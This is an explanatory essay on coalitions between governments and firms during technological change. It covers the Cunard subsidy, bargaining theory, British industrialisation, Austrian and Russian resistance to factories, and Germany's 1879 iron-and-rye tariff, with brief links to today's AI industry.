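# Coalitions of political and economic power in technological transitions, from industrialisation to frontier AI

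## What a coalition between government and business is

Governments and businesses have repeatedly formed alliances around new technologies. A government can grant a charter, a contract or protection from competitors, and a firm can build the railway, the cable or the computer system that the government wants but cannot easily build itself. Some of these exchanges end once the firm has been paid, while others last for decades and change how both sides behave. The lasting alliances range from those involving British factories in the late eighteenth century to those involving the companies that now train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. How far the earlier alliances help to predict the latest is an open question.

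A 1903 agreement between the British government and the Cunard Steamship Company put such an exchange in writing. The American financier J. P. Morgan had been buying the leading transatlantic shipping lines, and Cunard could not afford the ships it needed to compete. Under the terms reproduced in Maritime History of the Great Lakes, the government lent Cunard up to £2.6 million for two liners that could average 24 to 25 knots, and promised £150,000 a year for twenty years on top of the mail contract. Cunard submitted the plans to the Admiralty for approval, mortgaged its whole fleet as security, and agreed to sell or hire any of its present or future ships to the government at reasonable rates. It also had to remain a British company with mainly British crews, according to Papers Past's *Cunard Company*, a cabled newspaper summary. An earlier press report, held by the National Library of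 New Zealand, mentions a promise not to raise freight rates unduly or give foreigners better ones.

Both sides had alternatives. Cunard could presumably have sold to Morgan, as the other leading British lines had. The government had its own agreement with Morgan on the wartime use of his combine's ships, according to a parliamentary question in Hansard (1903). It is less clear whether the subsidy was good value. A sceptical article in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes archive put it at half of what the combine guaranteed the German lines each year, too little to stop Morgan if he really was about to capture the Atlantic trade. A member of parliament later asked what the nation got for its money and whether it could stop paying, and the minister referred him to the agreement, which ran for twenty years (Hansard, 1908).

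### Where a coalition differs from other dealings

From here on, "coalition" means a lasting exchange in which officeholders and firms each supply what the other needs and adjust their conduct to keep the exchange going. This differs from a ruler's "winning coalition", the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. The adjustment matters as much as the duration. If the Admiralty had only ordered two fast ships and paid for them, that would have been procurement, and Cunard alone would have decided its ownership, crews and freight rates.

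Regulation normally binds every firm of a given kind, whether or not the firm agrees. The boundary between regulation and bargaining is less clear when officials make promises to individual firms. The contracts in *United States v. Winstar Corporation*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1996, were bargains that looked like regulation from outside. The federal government had offered certain firms in a regulated industry particular regulatory treatment in exchange for taking on liabilities.

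Bribery differs from a coalition in who receives the payment. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes the tender for a temporary national data centre in Indonesia, where investigators found that a small group of officials had rigged the process in exchange for kickbacks, at an estimated cost to the state of 140.8 billion rupiah. The kickbacks went to the officials, and the government as a whole gained nothing. Bribes can still hold a coalition together, and the World Bank warns that such conduct may become systemic where checks fail. Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms rather than the public, may result from a coalition. It can also happen without one, for instance if officials slowly adopt an industry's view of the world and ask for nothing in return.

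A coalition between government and business is not bad by definition. Cunard's was public, and parliament voted on it. The World Bank worries about arrangements that become "too cooperative", in which connected firms receive government-backed contracts and help to extend the state's power over its citizens.

### What each side can supply

Most of what a state can offer comes from its control of law and force. It can create legal rights, such as a patent, a licence or a right of way. It can use a tariff, a subsidy or a monopoly to create rents, which are incomes above what competition would allow. It can sign contracts for things that do not exist yet. In 1857 the U.S. Congress authorised the Secretary of State to contract for the use of a telegraph cable between Newfoundland and Ireland. The government could provide up to two ships to help lay the cable and pay up to $70,000 a year once it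 worked. A state can also use coercion on a firm's behalf, for example against strikers or smugglers, and keep rivals out of the market.

Firms bring revenue, whether as taxes, fees or loans, and the technical capacity to build and run what the state wants. They also bring information about the public and about the technology itself. The World Bank notes that officials writing AI policy may depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate to explain what the systems can do, and that governments increasingly ask technology companies for the personal data they hold. Firms also bring campaign money and control of communication. Control of communication is unusual because it directly affects whether officeholders keep their jobs. It is also harder to replace a friendly broadcaster just before an election than to replace lost tax revenue, which a government can do by borrowing.

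Each side can also withhold what it has. The World Bank lists export controls, market access, procurement rules and supply-chain risk designations among the ways governments can put pressure on AI firms. The firms can scale back or leave, which gives them leverage even when nobody mentions the possibility, because switching suppliers is expensive.

### How the two sides divide the gains

Knowing what each party brings does not settle who gets how much. The standard starting point is a short paper by the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two parties who can both gain by cooperating, and asked what each should expect to get. He imposed three conditions on the answer:

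- The parties do not settle for an outcome if another available one would make both better off.
- If they would choose a certain deal from a long list of possibilities, they still choose it after someone strikes other items off the list.
- If their positions are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all three: the parties pick the deal that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from the party's outside option, meaning what it could get with no deal. When the parties can also pay each other in money, and each values money at a roughly constant rate, each side gets its outside option plus half of the surplus.

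In symbols, let V be the joint value of the deal, s the state's outside option and f the firm's. The state's share x maximises (x − s)(V − x − f), which gives

x = s + (V − s − f)/2,

and the firm gets the rest. Suppose the deal is worth 70, the state could get 20 without it and the firm 10. The surplus is 70 − 30 = 40, so each side adds 20 to its outside option and they end up with 40 and 30. The table shows what happens when one option changes and the joint value stays at 70.

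| Situation | State's option | Firm's option | Surplus | State gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| A rival firm courts the state | 40 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| The firm has sunk its investment | 20 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 25 |

The rival in the second row never has to win the contract. Its presence alone moves 10 units from the firm to the state.

The equal split rests on strong assumptions. Nash assumed that the parties were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A state fails that last condition almost by definition, since it can worsen a firm's outside option by taxing, prosecuting or expropriating it if it refuses to deal. Full information is also doubtful because, as the World Bank points out, officials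 learn about the technology from the firms. The numbers are therefore not estimates of any real bargain, but they can show which way a bargain should move when circumstances change.

Another objection is to how the formula treats outside options. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that an outside option affects the final deal only if a bargainer would actually leave to take it, and their laboratory results favoured this view over the conventional formula. On this view, if the two sides in the example are equally patient and earn nothing while they argue, they would split the 70 evenly, because 35 is more than the state's option of 20 or the firm's option of 10. If a rival raises the state's option to 40, the firm must concede 40 and keep 30. But if the firm's option falls from 10 to 0, the deal does not change, because the firm would not have left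 for 10.

The two approaches never give opposite answers, but they differ on whether a weak alternative counts at all, so it matters in each historical case whether the alternative was real. Cunard's seems to have been, since Morgan had money and had already bought Cunard's competitors.

### How a new technology changes alliances

A new technology can change this arithmetic in several ways. It may give the state a second supplier, as in the table's second row. It may create new rents. If the joint value rises from 70 to 100 and the outside options stay the same, the split becomes 55 and 45, and both partners have more reason to stay together. It may also bring in a newcomer that can outbid one of the partners. Suppose the newcomer offers the state 65. The two outside options now add up to 75, which is more than the old partners can produce together, so no division of the 70 would keep both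 of them, and the coalition ends even if it had worked well.

The joint value includes only what the two bargainers receive. Part of the 70 may come from customers who pay a monopoly price, or from competitors shut out by a licence, and the formula leaves out their losses. The World Bank cites research from several countries in which politically connected firms tended to survive, while industries with a higher share of such firms had lower growth and productivity. This correlation may arise because weak industries attract more political favours, but it is also what one would expect if some coalitions benefit their members at other people's expense.

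### Bargains that decay, and bargains that do not

The third row of the table simplifies the obsolescing bargain, the best-known theory of how such deals change over time. In this theory, a firm loses bargaining power once it has sunk money into assets it cannot move. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies, set it out in his book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how the bargain between a firm and a host government changes over time. At first the firm can choose among several countries, or has skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Then the firm builds its mine or plant, which becomes a hostage. Profits may turn out larger than anyone expected and flow abroad, local competitors learn the business, and the government comes to think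 it is getting too little. It asks for higher taxes or new conditions, and in extreme cases it takes the assets. Vernon summarised the government's attitude by this stage as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*).

Contracts only partly protect the firm, because the government that signs them also makes the law. In a few cases, American courts have awarded billions of dollars to firms whose contracts were disrupted by later legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes with Existing Contracts* (2012), but the general principle is that governments need room to deal with new problems.

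The evidence for Vernon's theory is mixed. The nationalisations of the early 1970s fit it well, though their outcomes also depended on politics. Eden and colleagues, citing a study by Theodore Moran, recount that when Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built up allies at home and abroad and recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. In manufacturing, companies' bargaining power often did not decline after they invested. A study of foreign car makers in Mexico found that the government was strongest when the companies entered, and that they gained power afterwards as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. The promise of further technology also kept the government interested.

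The same formula can fit the Mexican result. Suppose the firm's outside option has fallen to 0, but the state now relies so heavily on the firm's next generation of equipment that the state's outside option has also fallen, from 20 to 0. The surplus is then the whole 70 and each side gets 35, so the firm gets more than the 30 it started with, despite its sunk investment. The split depends on which side would lose more from a break.

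The AI industry combines both situations. The World Bank applies Vernon's argument to data centres and chip plants, which are expensive and fixed in place, and expects wary firms to shorten their commitments and transfer less know-how. But a company that keeps releasing better models may also have the car makers' defence.

### Four questions, and the cases that are easy to miss

Comparing alliances across two and a half centuries requires asking the same four questions about each: what the state supplied, what the firms supplied, who was left out, and what ended or changed the arrangement. We ask about outsiders because the bargaining formula does not include them. We ask what ended or changed the arrangement because a deal that looked permanent to those who signed it may have depended on an outside option that a later invention altered.

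Even good answers will mislead if an alliance formed in every case studied. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained why in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990), where she tested a popular claim that repressing labour helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had reached it by studying fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all of which kept their unions under control. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. The relationship all but disappeared, because plenty of slow-growing countries had repressed their workers too. Repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative.

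The same problem arises in studying coalitions. Cunard's deal involved a foreign threat, a nervous navy and a national company short of cash, but successful deals alone cannot show that these conditions produce coalitions. Testing that would mean looking at governments that had all three and made no deal, and at rulers who saw a new technology coming and tried to keep it out. Such cases are harder to find, partly because a failed negotiation tends to leave fewer documents than a signed agreement. Geddes considers studies of successes alone useful for working out how something came about and for suggesting causes, but they cannot test those causes.

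Geddes's warning also applies to the choice of a final year. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in the early 1960s that Chile's competing groups would eventually see the futility of inflation and bring it under control. His figures stopped in 1961, after two unusually calm years. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign that the groups had learned this. Any account of AI firms and governments that stops in 2026 risks the same error, because it covers only a few years of dealings and we can't yet know whether the most recent years are typical.

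## Industrialisation in Britain, and its opponents in Russia and Austria, 1760–1860

Geddes warned against studying only the alliances that formed, and European industrialisation also offers cases where none did. Between about 1760 and 1860 British manufacturers mechanised the spinning, weaving and finishing of cloth, and a Parliament made up mostly of landowners helped them against the craftsmen whose work the machines replaced. For much of the same period the rulers of Austria and Russia discouraged factories and railways, although they could see how both were benefiting Britain.

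British ministers and manufacturers can be called a coalition because they kept making concessions to each other for decades, although they had no written agreement like the one between Cunard and the government in 1903. Before 1832 Manchester and Birmingham had no members of parliament (MPs) of their own, so their manufacturers had to lobby from outside parliament. This could work, as in 1785, when the government dropped a new tax on cotton cloth after Lancashire firms protested.

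### Why landowners sided with manufacturers

English law had once protected hand workers. Sixteenth-century statutes required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades, limited the number of looms a country clothier could keep, and banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of woollen cloth before shearing. Governments of that era worried more about unemployment and disorder than about output. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) quotes the historian Christopher Hill's judgement that the official attitude to industry in the early seventeenth century was hostile or at best indifferent.

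By 1800 many employers ignored these laws. When clothiers in Yorkshire and the west of England brought in gig mills and shearing frames, the cloth workers hired lawyers and petitioned Parliament to enforce the old rules. Parliament suspended the woollen statutes in 1803, repealed most of them in 1809, and abolished the compulsory apprenticeships in 1814.

Some workers turned to breaking machines. The Luddites, named after the mythical Ned Ludd, began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, where stocking knitters smashed the frames of employers who cut wages or sold shoddy goods. In 1812 the movement spread to the cloth finishers of Yorkshire and the weavers of Lancashire. The government sent troops, usually estimated at about 12,000, and Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812, which raised the penalty for destroying a stocking frame from transportation to death. In January 1813 the authorities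 hanged seventeen men at York. The knitters had meanwhile tried legal means again, and a bill to regulate their trade passed the Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

The state therefore provided manufacturers with soldiers and freedom from the old rules, and banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824. Manufacturers provided exports, jobs and a growing volume of taxable trade during a long and expensive war with France.

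Landowners also had reasons to favour this exchange. Many owned coal, canal shares or land near growing towns, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that such diversified wealth let the aristocracy profit from industry. The aristocracy's hold on power also looked safe, since the House of Lords could veto any law. Crowds that broke machines, however, threatened property in general, and the French Revolution was a recent memory.

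The craftsmen had little to offer in return. Most could not vote, and it was a crime for them to bargain together. As long as the state had enough troops, its outside option in the bargaining formula was almost as good as any deal with them. In Viswanath's interview *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Daron Acemoglu cites the ban on unions and the lack of democracy as reasons why workers' real incomes stagnated or fell while factory owners grew rich. Historians still argue over how far wages lagged.

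Parliament may have acted partly from conviction rather than as part of an exchange with manufacturers. By 1809 many members believed the old trade regulations were harmful, and they might have repealed them even if no manufacturer had asked.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The best statistical evidence on who resisted machines comes from farming. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy them. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest in England. These are known as the Swing riots, after the fictitious "Captain Swing".

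Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether threshing machines caused the riots. To locate the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms with a machine or from makers listing their customers. They added the machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture. Across 9,674 parishes, the probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in those without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in those with one. After they controlled for population density, occupations and distance from the first riot, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

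This correlation could understate the effect of the machines, if farmers avoided them where they expected trouble, or overstate it, if something else made both machines and riots more likely. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. As the share of heavy soil in a parish rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the number of recorded machines falls by about half, and so does the number of riots. Before 1830, heavy soil made no significant difference to unrest, as one would expect if soil affected unrest only through the machines.

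Using only the variation in machine numbers that soil explains, they estimate that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That figure is hard to take literally, because the average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which would imply about 0.4 riots per parish, more than took place. The estimate is so large partly because most machines never appeared in print. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had advertised one, so each recorded machine probably stands for several others. The evidence that machines made riots more likely is much stronger than the evidence on how much more likely.

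A poor harvest in 1830 and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the outbreak to a wildfire. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, though Caprettini and Voth call this comparison only suggestive. The reason is presumably that labourers near a town could leave for other work. If so, the factories that displaced some craftsmen also reduced unrest in the surrounding countryside.

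The state's response resembled that of 1812. Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19. The rioters may have had some local success. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier draft of the published article, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article's conclusions do not repeat this.

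### The alliance on new terms, 1832–1847

Caprettini and Voth, citing research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, write that the riots led to a period of institutional reform. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished 56 small boroughs, many of them under a landowner's control, and gave seats to Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and other industrial towns. In the boroughs, men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year could now vote. Most manufacturers and shopkeepers met this requirement, but most of their workers did not. Manufacturers could therefore offer a government votes as well as revenue, which made their support more valuable.

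The Factory Acts show that mill owners did not get everything they wanted. The 1833 Act barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children, and appointed four inspectors to enforce the rules. Many landowners could vote for such laws at little cost to themselves, because mill owners bore the expense. The Conservative prime minister Sir Robert Peel resisted shorter hours, and his government survived one vote on factory reform only because he made it a vote of confidence, according to The Victorian Web.

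The hardest renegotiation was over the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. The 1815 law kept out foreign wheat until the British price reached 80 shillings a quarter (about 220 kilograms), and later versions used a sliding tariff. The laws raised landowners' rents. Manufacturers objected that expensive bread pushed up wages and that foreigners who could not sell grain to Britain had less money to spend on British cloth. In 1838 a group of manufacturers in Manchester founded what became the Anti-Corn Law League. Farmers formed an opposing Anti-League in 1844, led by the Dukes of Buckingham and Richmond.

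Peel came to power in 1841 leading a party committed to protection. After the Irish potato crop failed in 1845, he proposed phasing out the Corn Laws. The bill passed the Commons in May 1846 by 327 votes to 229, as The Spectator's *Postscript* reported that weekend. About two-thirds of the Conservatives voted against the bill, so repeal depended on the opposition and on the Conservative minority who supported Peel, the Peelites.

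In *Ideology, party and interests in the British Parliament of 1841–47*, Schonhardt-Bailey (2003) examines why the Peelites voted as they did. She used NOMINATE, a technique that places legislators on a scale according to who votes with whom. She then tried to separate the part of each member's position that reflected his constituency's economy from the part that reflected party or personal ideology. She found that the Conservatives were an alliance of two groups. Most represented farming districts that wanted protection, while the Peelites' districts leaned more towards free trade. Until 1846 the Peelites voted according to a general Conservative ideology anyway. Then they abruptly switched to voting more as their constituents would have wished.

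Schonhardt-Bailey describes this as a change from trustees, who follow their own judgement of the national interest, to delegates, who follow their voters. She used an earlier dataset, *British Parliamentary Divisions on Repeal of the Corn Laws*, to test why constituency pressure had grown. She hypothesised that the 1832 reform and the growth and diversification of exports had made protection more politically damaging for MPs. *One case to rule them all* (2009), a review essay on her later book, points out that the Peelites nonetheless went on defending their votes in the language of trustees.

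The political scientist Timothy McKeown's earlier *Politics of Corn Law Repeal and Theories of Commercial Policy* gives ideology a smaller role. It finds that members' votes were systematically related to their own and their constituents' economic and political interests, and that nobody had substantiated the claim that ideology independently caused change. Both scholars think constituency interests mattered. But those interests can't have changed much between 1845 and 1846, so they don't explain the timing of repeal without some account of Peel's decision. Measuring ideology as whatever interests leave unexplained is also risky, because the remainder may include party discipline, fear of famine or Peel's persuasion.

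Repeal changed the terms of the alliance without ending it. Landowners gave up the extra income from the tariff but kept most of their political power. The Conservative Party suffered more. West (2025), in *Why Disraeli deserved political oblivion for splitting Peel's Conservatives*, calculates that the party governed for little more than two of the next twenty years, while the Peelites joined the new Liberal Party. In 1847 protectionist landowners who had just lost their tariff helped pass a law limiting women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. Some of them may have wanted revenge on the mill owners, but reformers had been demanding the ten-hour day since the early 1830s.

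Most workers remained outside the alliance. The Chartists, who demanded the vote for all men, presented mass petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and Parliament rejected all three.

### Austria and Russia keep industry out

The Austrian emperor Francis I reigned from 1792 to 1835 and spent much of that time fighting revolutionary France or its heirs. He and his officials believed factories would create a class of urban workers who would carry revolutionary ideas. In 1802 his government restricted new factories in Vienna. According to a historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, Francis refused plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". He did allow a horse-drawn railway between Linz and Budweis, which suggests his fear was not absolute, but Austria's first steam railway opened only after his death.

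Nicholas I of Russia began his reign in 1825 by putting down a revolt of army officers. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, opposed railways because he thought they would encourage "frequent and useless travel" and a restless spirit. In 1849 the government banned new spinning mills and iron foundries in Moscow. According to the historian Paul Gregory, quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities, railways would let them move about, and education would create opponents of the monarchy.

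Russia built at least three railway lines under Nicholas, although Acemoglu and Robinson write that it built only one. A short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, another linked Warsaw to the Austrian frontier in the 1840s, and the line from St Petersburg to Moscow opened in 1851. Nicholas approved the Moscow line against the advice of most of his ministers. Even so, Russia had only about 1,000 kilometres of track when he died in 1855, less than a tenth of the British total.

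By then Russia was losing the Crimean War. Britain and France supplied their armies by steamship, while Russian troops and supplies travelled by road, because no railway ran south of Moscow. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, concluded that technological backwardness left the country open to attack. The state now urgently wanted private investment in railways, so his government guaranteed returns to investors who built them. It also freed the serfs in 1861 and introduced a western legal system.

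Austria changed course after the revolutions of 1848. The government freed the peasants from their remaining feudal duties and then vigorously promoted industry.

### When it pays a ruler to block a technology

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers may block an innovation that would enlarge the economy they tax because they fear it will make them easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect. Under Nash's bargaining formula, a larger joint value should leave both sides better off, and the new industrialists might promise to share their gains with a ruler who lets them in. But he has no reason to believe them, because he cannot make them pay once he has lost power.

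Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group sure of keeping power can always tax or redistribute some of the gains from an invention to itself. Their account differs from the more familiar idea that people block an invention because it would cost them money. British craftsmen lost income but could not stop the machines, while landowners, who had the power to do so, tolerated industry even though they expected to lose from it in some ways.

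The model has three kinds of player: the citizens, an incumbent ruler, and an endless supply of possible replacements. In each period they move in this order:

1. The economy begins at some level of output, A.
2. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, which would raise output to αA, where α is greater than 1.
3. Chance determines what it would cost the citizens to replace him.
4. The citizens decide whether to do so.
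5. If they replace him, the new ruler decides whether to adopt the technology.
6. Whoever is in power sets the tax.

Adopting the technology costs nothing, and a new ruler always adopts it. An incumbent may hesitate because innovating in step 2 can lower the cost of replacing him in step 3. That cost, as a share of output, averages μ if he innovated and γμ if he did not, where γ is at least 1. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the average. A high μ therefore means a secure ruler who faces little political competition, and a high γ means that innovation would greatly reduce his security.

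Citizens keep a ruler who innovated unless replacing him would cost less than nothing, which can happen if he is incompetent. They keep a ruler who blocked only if replacing him would cost at least α − 1, the gain that a newcomer would bring. The chances of survival are therefore

½ + μ if he innovates, and

½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks,

with each limited to the range from 0 to 1. The ruler also cares about the size of the economy he will tax, so he multiplies the first chance by α. He blocks when

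α(½ + μ) < ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

As long as neither chance has reached its limit, this is the same as γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ).

Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent, so α is 1.1, and γ is 2.5. The table compares three rulers.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he innovates | Value of innovating | Chance of survival if he blocks | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
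| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Innovates |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Innovates |

A ruler with no advantage over his rivals accepts a new technology, because citizens would otherwise replace him with somebody who would. A ruler with a very large advantage also accepts it, because he will survive either way and wants the extra revenue. A ruler with a moderate advantage is fairly safe as long as nothing changes, but would lose much of that safety if he accepted. With these numbers, rulers block the technology when μ is between about 0.11 and 0.41, and they would never block one that raised output by more than 25 per cent.

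A foreign enemy gives a ruler more reason to innovate, because a poorer country is easier to invade and an invader would also remove him. With no enemy, a ruler with μ = 0.15 blocks, since innovating is worth 0.715 to him and blocking 0.775. If a severe threat leaves him an 88 per cent chance of escaping conquest when he innovates and 80 per cent when he blocks, innovating is worth 0.629 and blocking 0.620, so he innovates. Under this threat, rulers still block when μ is between about 0.16 and 0.33, a narrower range than without an enemy.

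Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a ruler who receives other income from holding power, such as the rents that Russian and Austrian elites drew from serfs or dependent peasants. New technology does not increase this income, but losing office would end it, so such a ruler is more likely to block the technology.

The model depends on the assumption that innovation makes rulers easier to replace. In a later version of their paper, Acemoglu and Robinson concede that without this assumption no ruler would block innovation, and they offer three justifications for it. New technology may enrich the ruler's rivals. It may cause unrest in new places, while his troops are stationed where unrest used to start. And a ruler who came to power under the old conditions may not suit the new ones. The Swing riots support the idea that machines can cause unrest, though Britain's rulers had allowed the machines.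 The model also leaves out people like the hand threshers, who lose from a new technology, because all its citizens gain.

### Testing the model on these countries

Acemoglu and Robinson treat nineteenth-century Britain's elite as politically secure. The landed aristocracy had the House of Lords, made concessions slowly, and remained strong in government into the twentieth century. Politicians in the United States faced strong competition, depended on voters, and subsidised railways. Elites in Austria and Russia were less secure than Britain's but faced less competition than American politicians, and they also had large rents to lose. Prussia's landowners resisted industry before 1848, when they felt insecure, and accepted it later as part of a tariff alliance with industrialists.

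Russia after 1856 fits the prediction about foreign threats well, but Austria fits it less well. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805 and again in 1809, when he occupied Vienna, yet Francis remained suspicious of industry for another quarter of a century. Prussia suffered a similar defeat in 1806 and responded with reforms. One could reply that France won because of its large armies and its generals, so Austrian officials had no reason to think factories would have saved them. Austria eventually changed after a revolution at home, but the threat in the model is a foreign invader.

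More seriously, nobody measured μ in advance. The Tsar appointed every minister and could veto any policy, which suggests he was very secure, and the model predicts that very secure rulers innovate. Russia fits the model only if he was afraid despite his power. Britain needed thousands of soldiers to keep order in 1812 and 1830, yet it counts as secure. If historians judge a government's security partly by how it treated industry, no case can contradict the model.

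Acemoglu and Robinson face this problem with the Ottoman Empire, whose sultans look secure but often resisted change. They answer that sultans were vulnerable to judges, soldiers and great landholders, who deposed Selim III in 1807 after he tried to reform the army and the taxes. This is good evidence about the sultans, but they found it by looking more closely at a case that did not fit their theory, and they may not have examined the cases that did fit as closely. In a footnote, they also ask why British landowners, who eventually lost power, did not foresee this and block industry.

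A fairer test would use measures that predate the outcome, such as how often rulers lost their thrones or how many people could vote. Acemoglu and Robinson report that before independence 50 to 80 per cent of white men in the American colonies could vote, compared with 10 to 15 per cent of men in Britain. This supports the classification of the United States, but does not show whether the British aristocracy was more secure than the Austrian one.

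## Germany and Japan: industrialists and the state, 1868–1914

After the Crimean War, Russia tried to use state guarantees to quickly build the kind of railway network that Britain had built with private money. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron generalised from such contrasts in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). Britain's early mills were cheap enough for their owners to expand out of profits. By the 1870s, a country starting to industrialise needed steelworks and railways, which cost far more, and it had less private capital to pay for them. In Germany, large banks supplied the capital through long-term loans and sat on firms' supervisory boards. Russia was poorer and its people trusted banks less, so the state raised the money through taxes.

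Gerschenkron's claim is about finance, but the same conditions favour close alliances with government. A few dozen steelmasters and bankers can agree on a demand more easily than a thousand small mill owners. The steelmasters and bankers have also sunk large sums in plant they cannot move, so a lasting tariff or contract is worth a lot to them. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) traces Europe's close cooperation between businesses, banks and governments to the late nineteenth century, when European countries were absorbing British technology. Industrialising late does not determine who allies with whom, though, and Germany and Japan formed their alliances in very different ways.

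### The German tariff of 1879

In the early 1870s Germany was moving towards free trade. It abolished the duty on pig iron in 1873 and most other iron duties at the start of 1877. But a financial crash in 1873 had left the ironworks short of orders, and railways and steamships were bringing in cheap grain from Russia and America. In *International Trade, Domestic Coalitions, and Liberty*, Gourevitch (1977) works out which duties each group would have wanted if it had cared only about its income.

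| Group | Duties on industrial goods | Duties on grain |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel makers | High, to keep out foreign metal | Low, because cheap food held down wages |
| Junkers (owners of large estates in the east) | Low, because they bought these goods | High |
| Makers of finished goods | Low, except on their own products | Low |
| Workers in heavy industry | High, to protect their jobs | Low |
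| Small farmers | Mixed | Mixed |

Germany adopted high duties on both iron and grain, although no group wanted both. Neither iron producers nor grain growers could win alone, so each group voted for a duty it disliked to get the one it wanted. Gourevitch considers this ordinary vote-trading, but he points out that a rival bargain was possible. Finished-goods makers, shippers, shopkeepers, many workers and the farmers of the west and south could have united for low duties, and they may even have been a majority of the electorate. Economic interests alone therefore do not explain the result.

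The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, decided the outcome. He had governed with the support of the National Liberals, who won 125 of the 382 seats in the first Reichstag, the national parliament, according to GHDI's *Election Results in Overview*. Many of them favoured free trade, and they wanted more control over spending. The imperial government depended partly on contributions from the member states, which the Reichstag approved each year. Customs duties would bring in money without an annual vote. Gourevitch adds that Bismarck and the emperor wanted to preserve the Junkers, who staffed much of the army and the executive, and to keep both institutions independent of parliament. The Junkers alone could not give Bismarck a majority. Industrialists could bring over part of the liberal vote, and they would then have a stake in a political order they had often opposed.

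The alliance came together in stages:

1. In 1876 manufacturers founded the Central Association of German Industrialists, and landowners founded an association for tax and economic reform.
2. In 1878, after two attempts on the emperor's life, Bismarck called an early election, and the liberal parties lost their majority. Lehmann-Hasemeyer (2010), in *The German Elections in the 1870s*, finds that the change came from farming voters who switched parties, and not from new voters.
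3. That autumn more than half of the new Reichstag signed a declaration in favour of tariff reform. Torp (2010), in *The "Coalition of 'Rye and Iron'" under the Pressure of Globalization*, counts 203 signatures.
4. In December Bismarck called publicly for duties on almost all imports.
5. In July 1879 the Reichstag passed the tariff by 217 votes to 117. To win over the Catholic Centre Party, Bismarck had to agree that most of any extra revenue would go to the member states, so he gained less financial independence than he had hoped.

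Grain and pig iron each now carried a duty of 1 mark per 100 kilograms. The duty on wheat and rye rose to 3 marks in 1885 and 5 marks in 1887.

Landowners may have cared less about grain duties than the alliance's nickname, the "marriage of iron and rye", implies. Torp cites research by Wolfram Pyta, who concluded that the farming associations mainly wanted lower property taxes. Customs revenue could help to pay for these cuts, so the tariff may have attracted the associations even before it had much effect on the price of rye.

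Tariffs raised the price of bread, on which the poor spent a larger share of their income than other households did. Manufacturers who used iron paid more for their materials. Exporters suffered too. According to a German government memorandum that Torp cites, exports to Russia fell from 215 million marks in 1880 to 124 million in 1887, though Russia was also raising tariffs for reasons of its own. The Social Democrats, the loudest critics of high food prices, could not organise freely because a law of 1878 had banned their associations and newspapers.

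### Grain for warships?

The alliance came under strain in the 1890s. Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, signed treaties that cut the grain duty to 3.5 marks in return for easier access to foreign markets. He told the Reichstag that Germany must export either goods or people. Industrialists gained from the treaties, but angry landowners founded the Agrarian League in 1893, and Caprivi lost office the following year.

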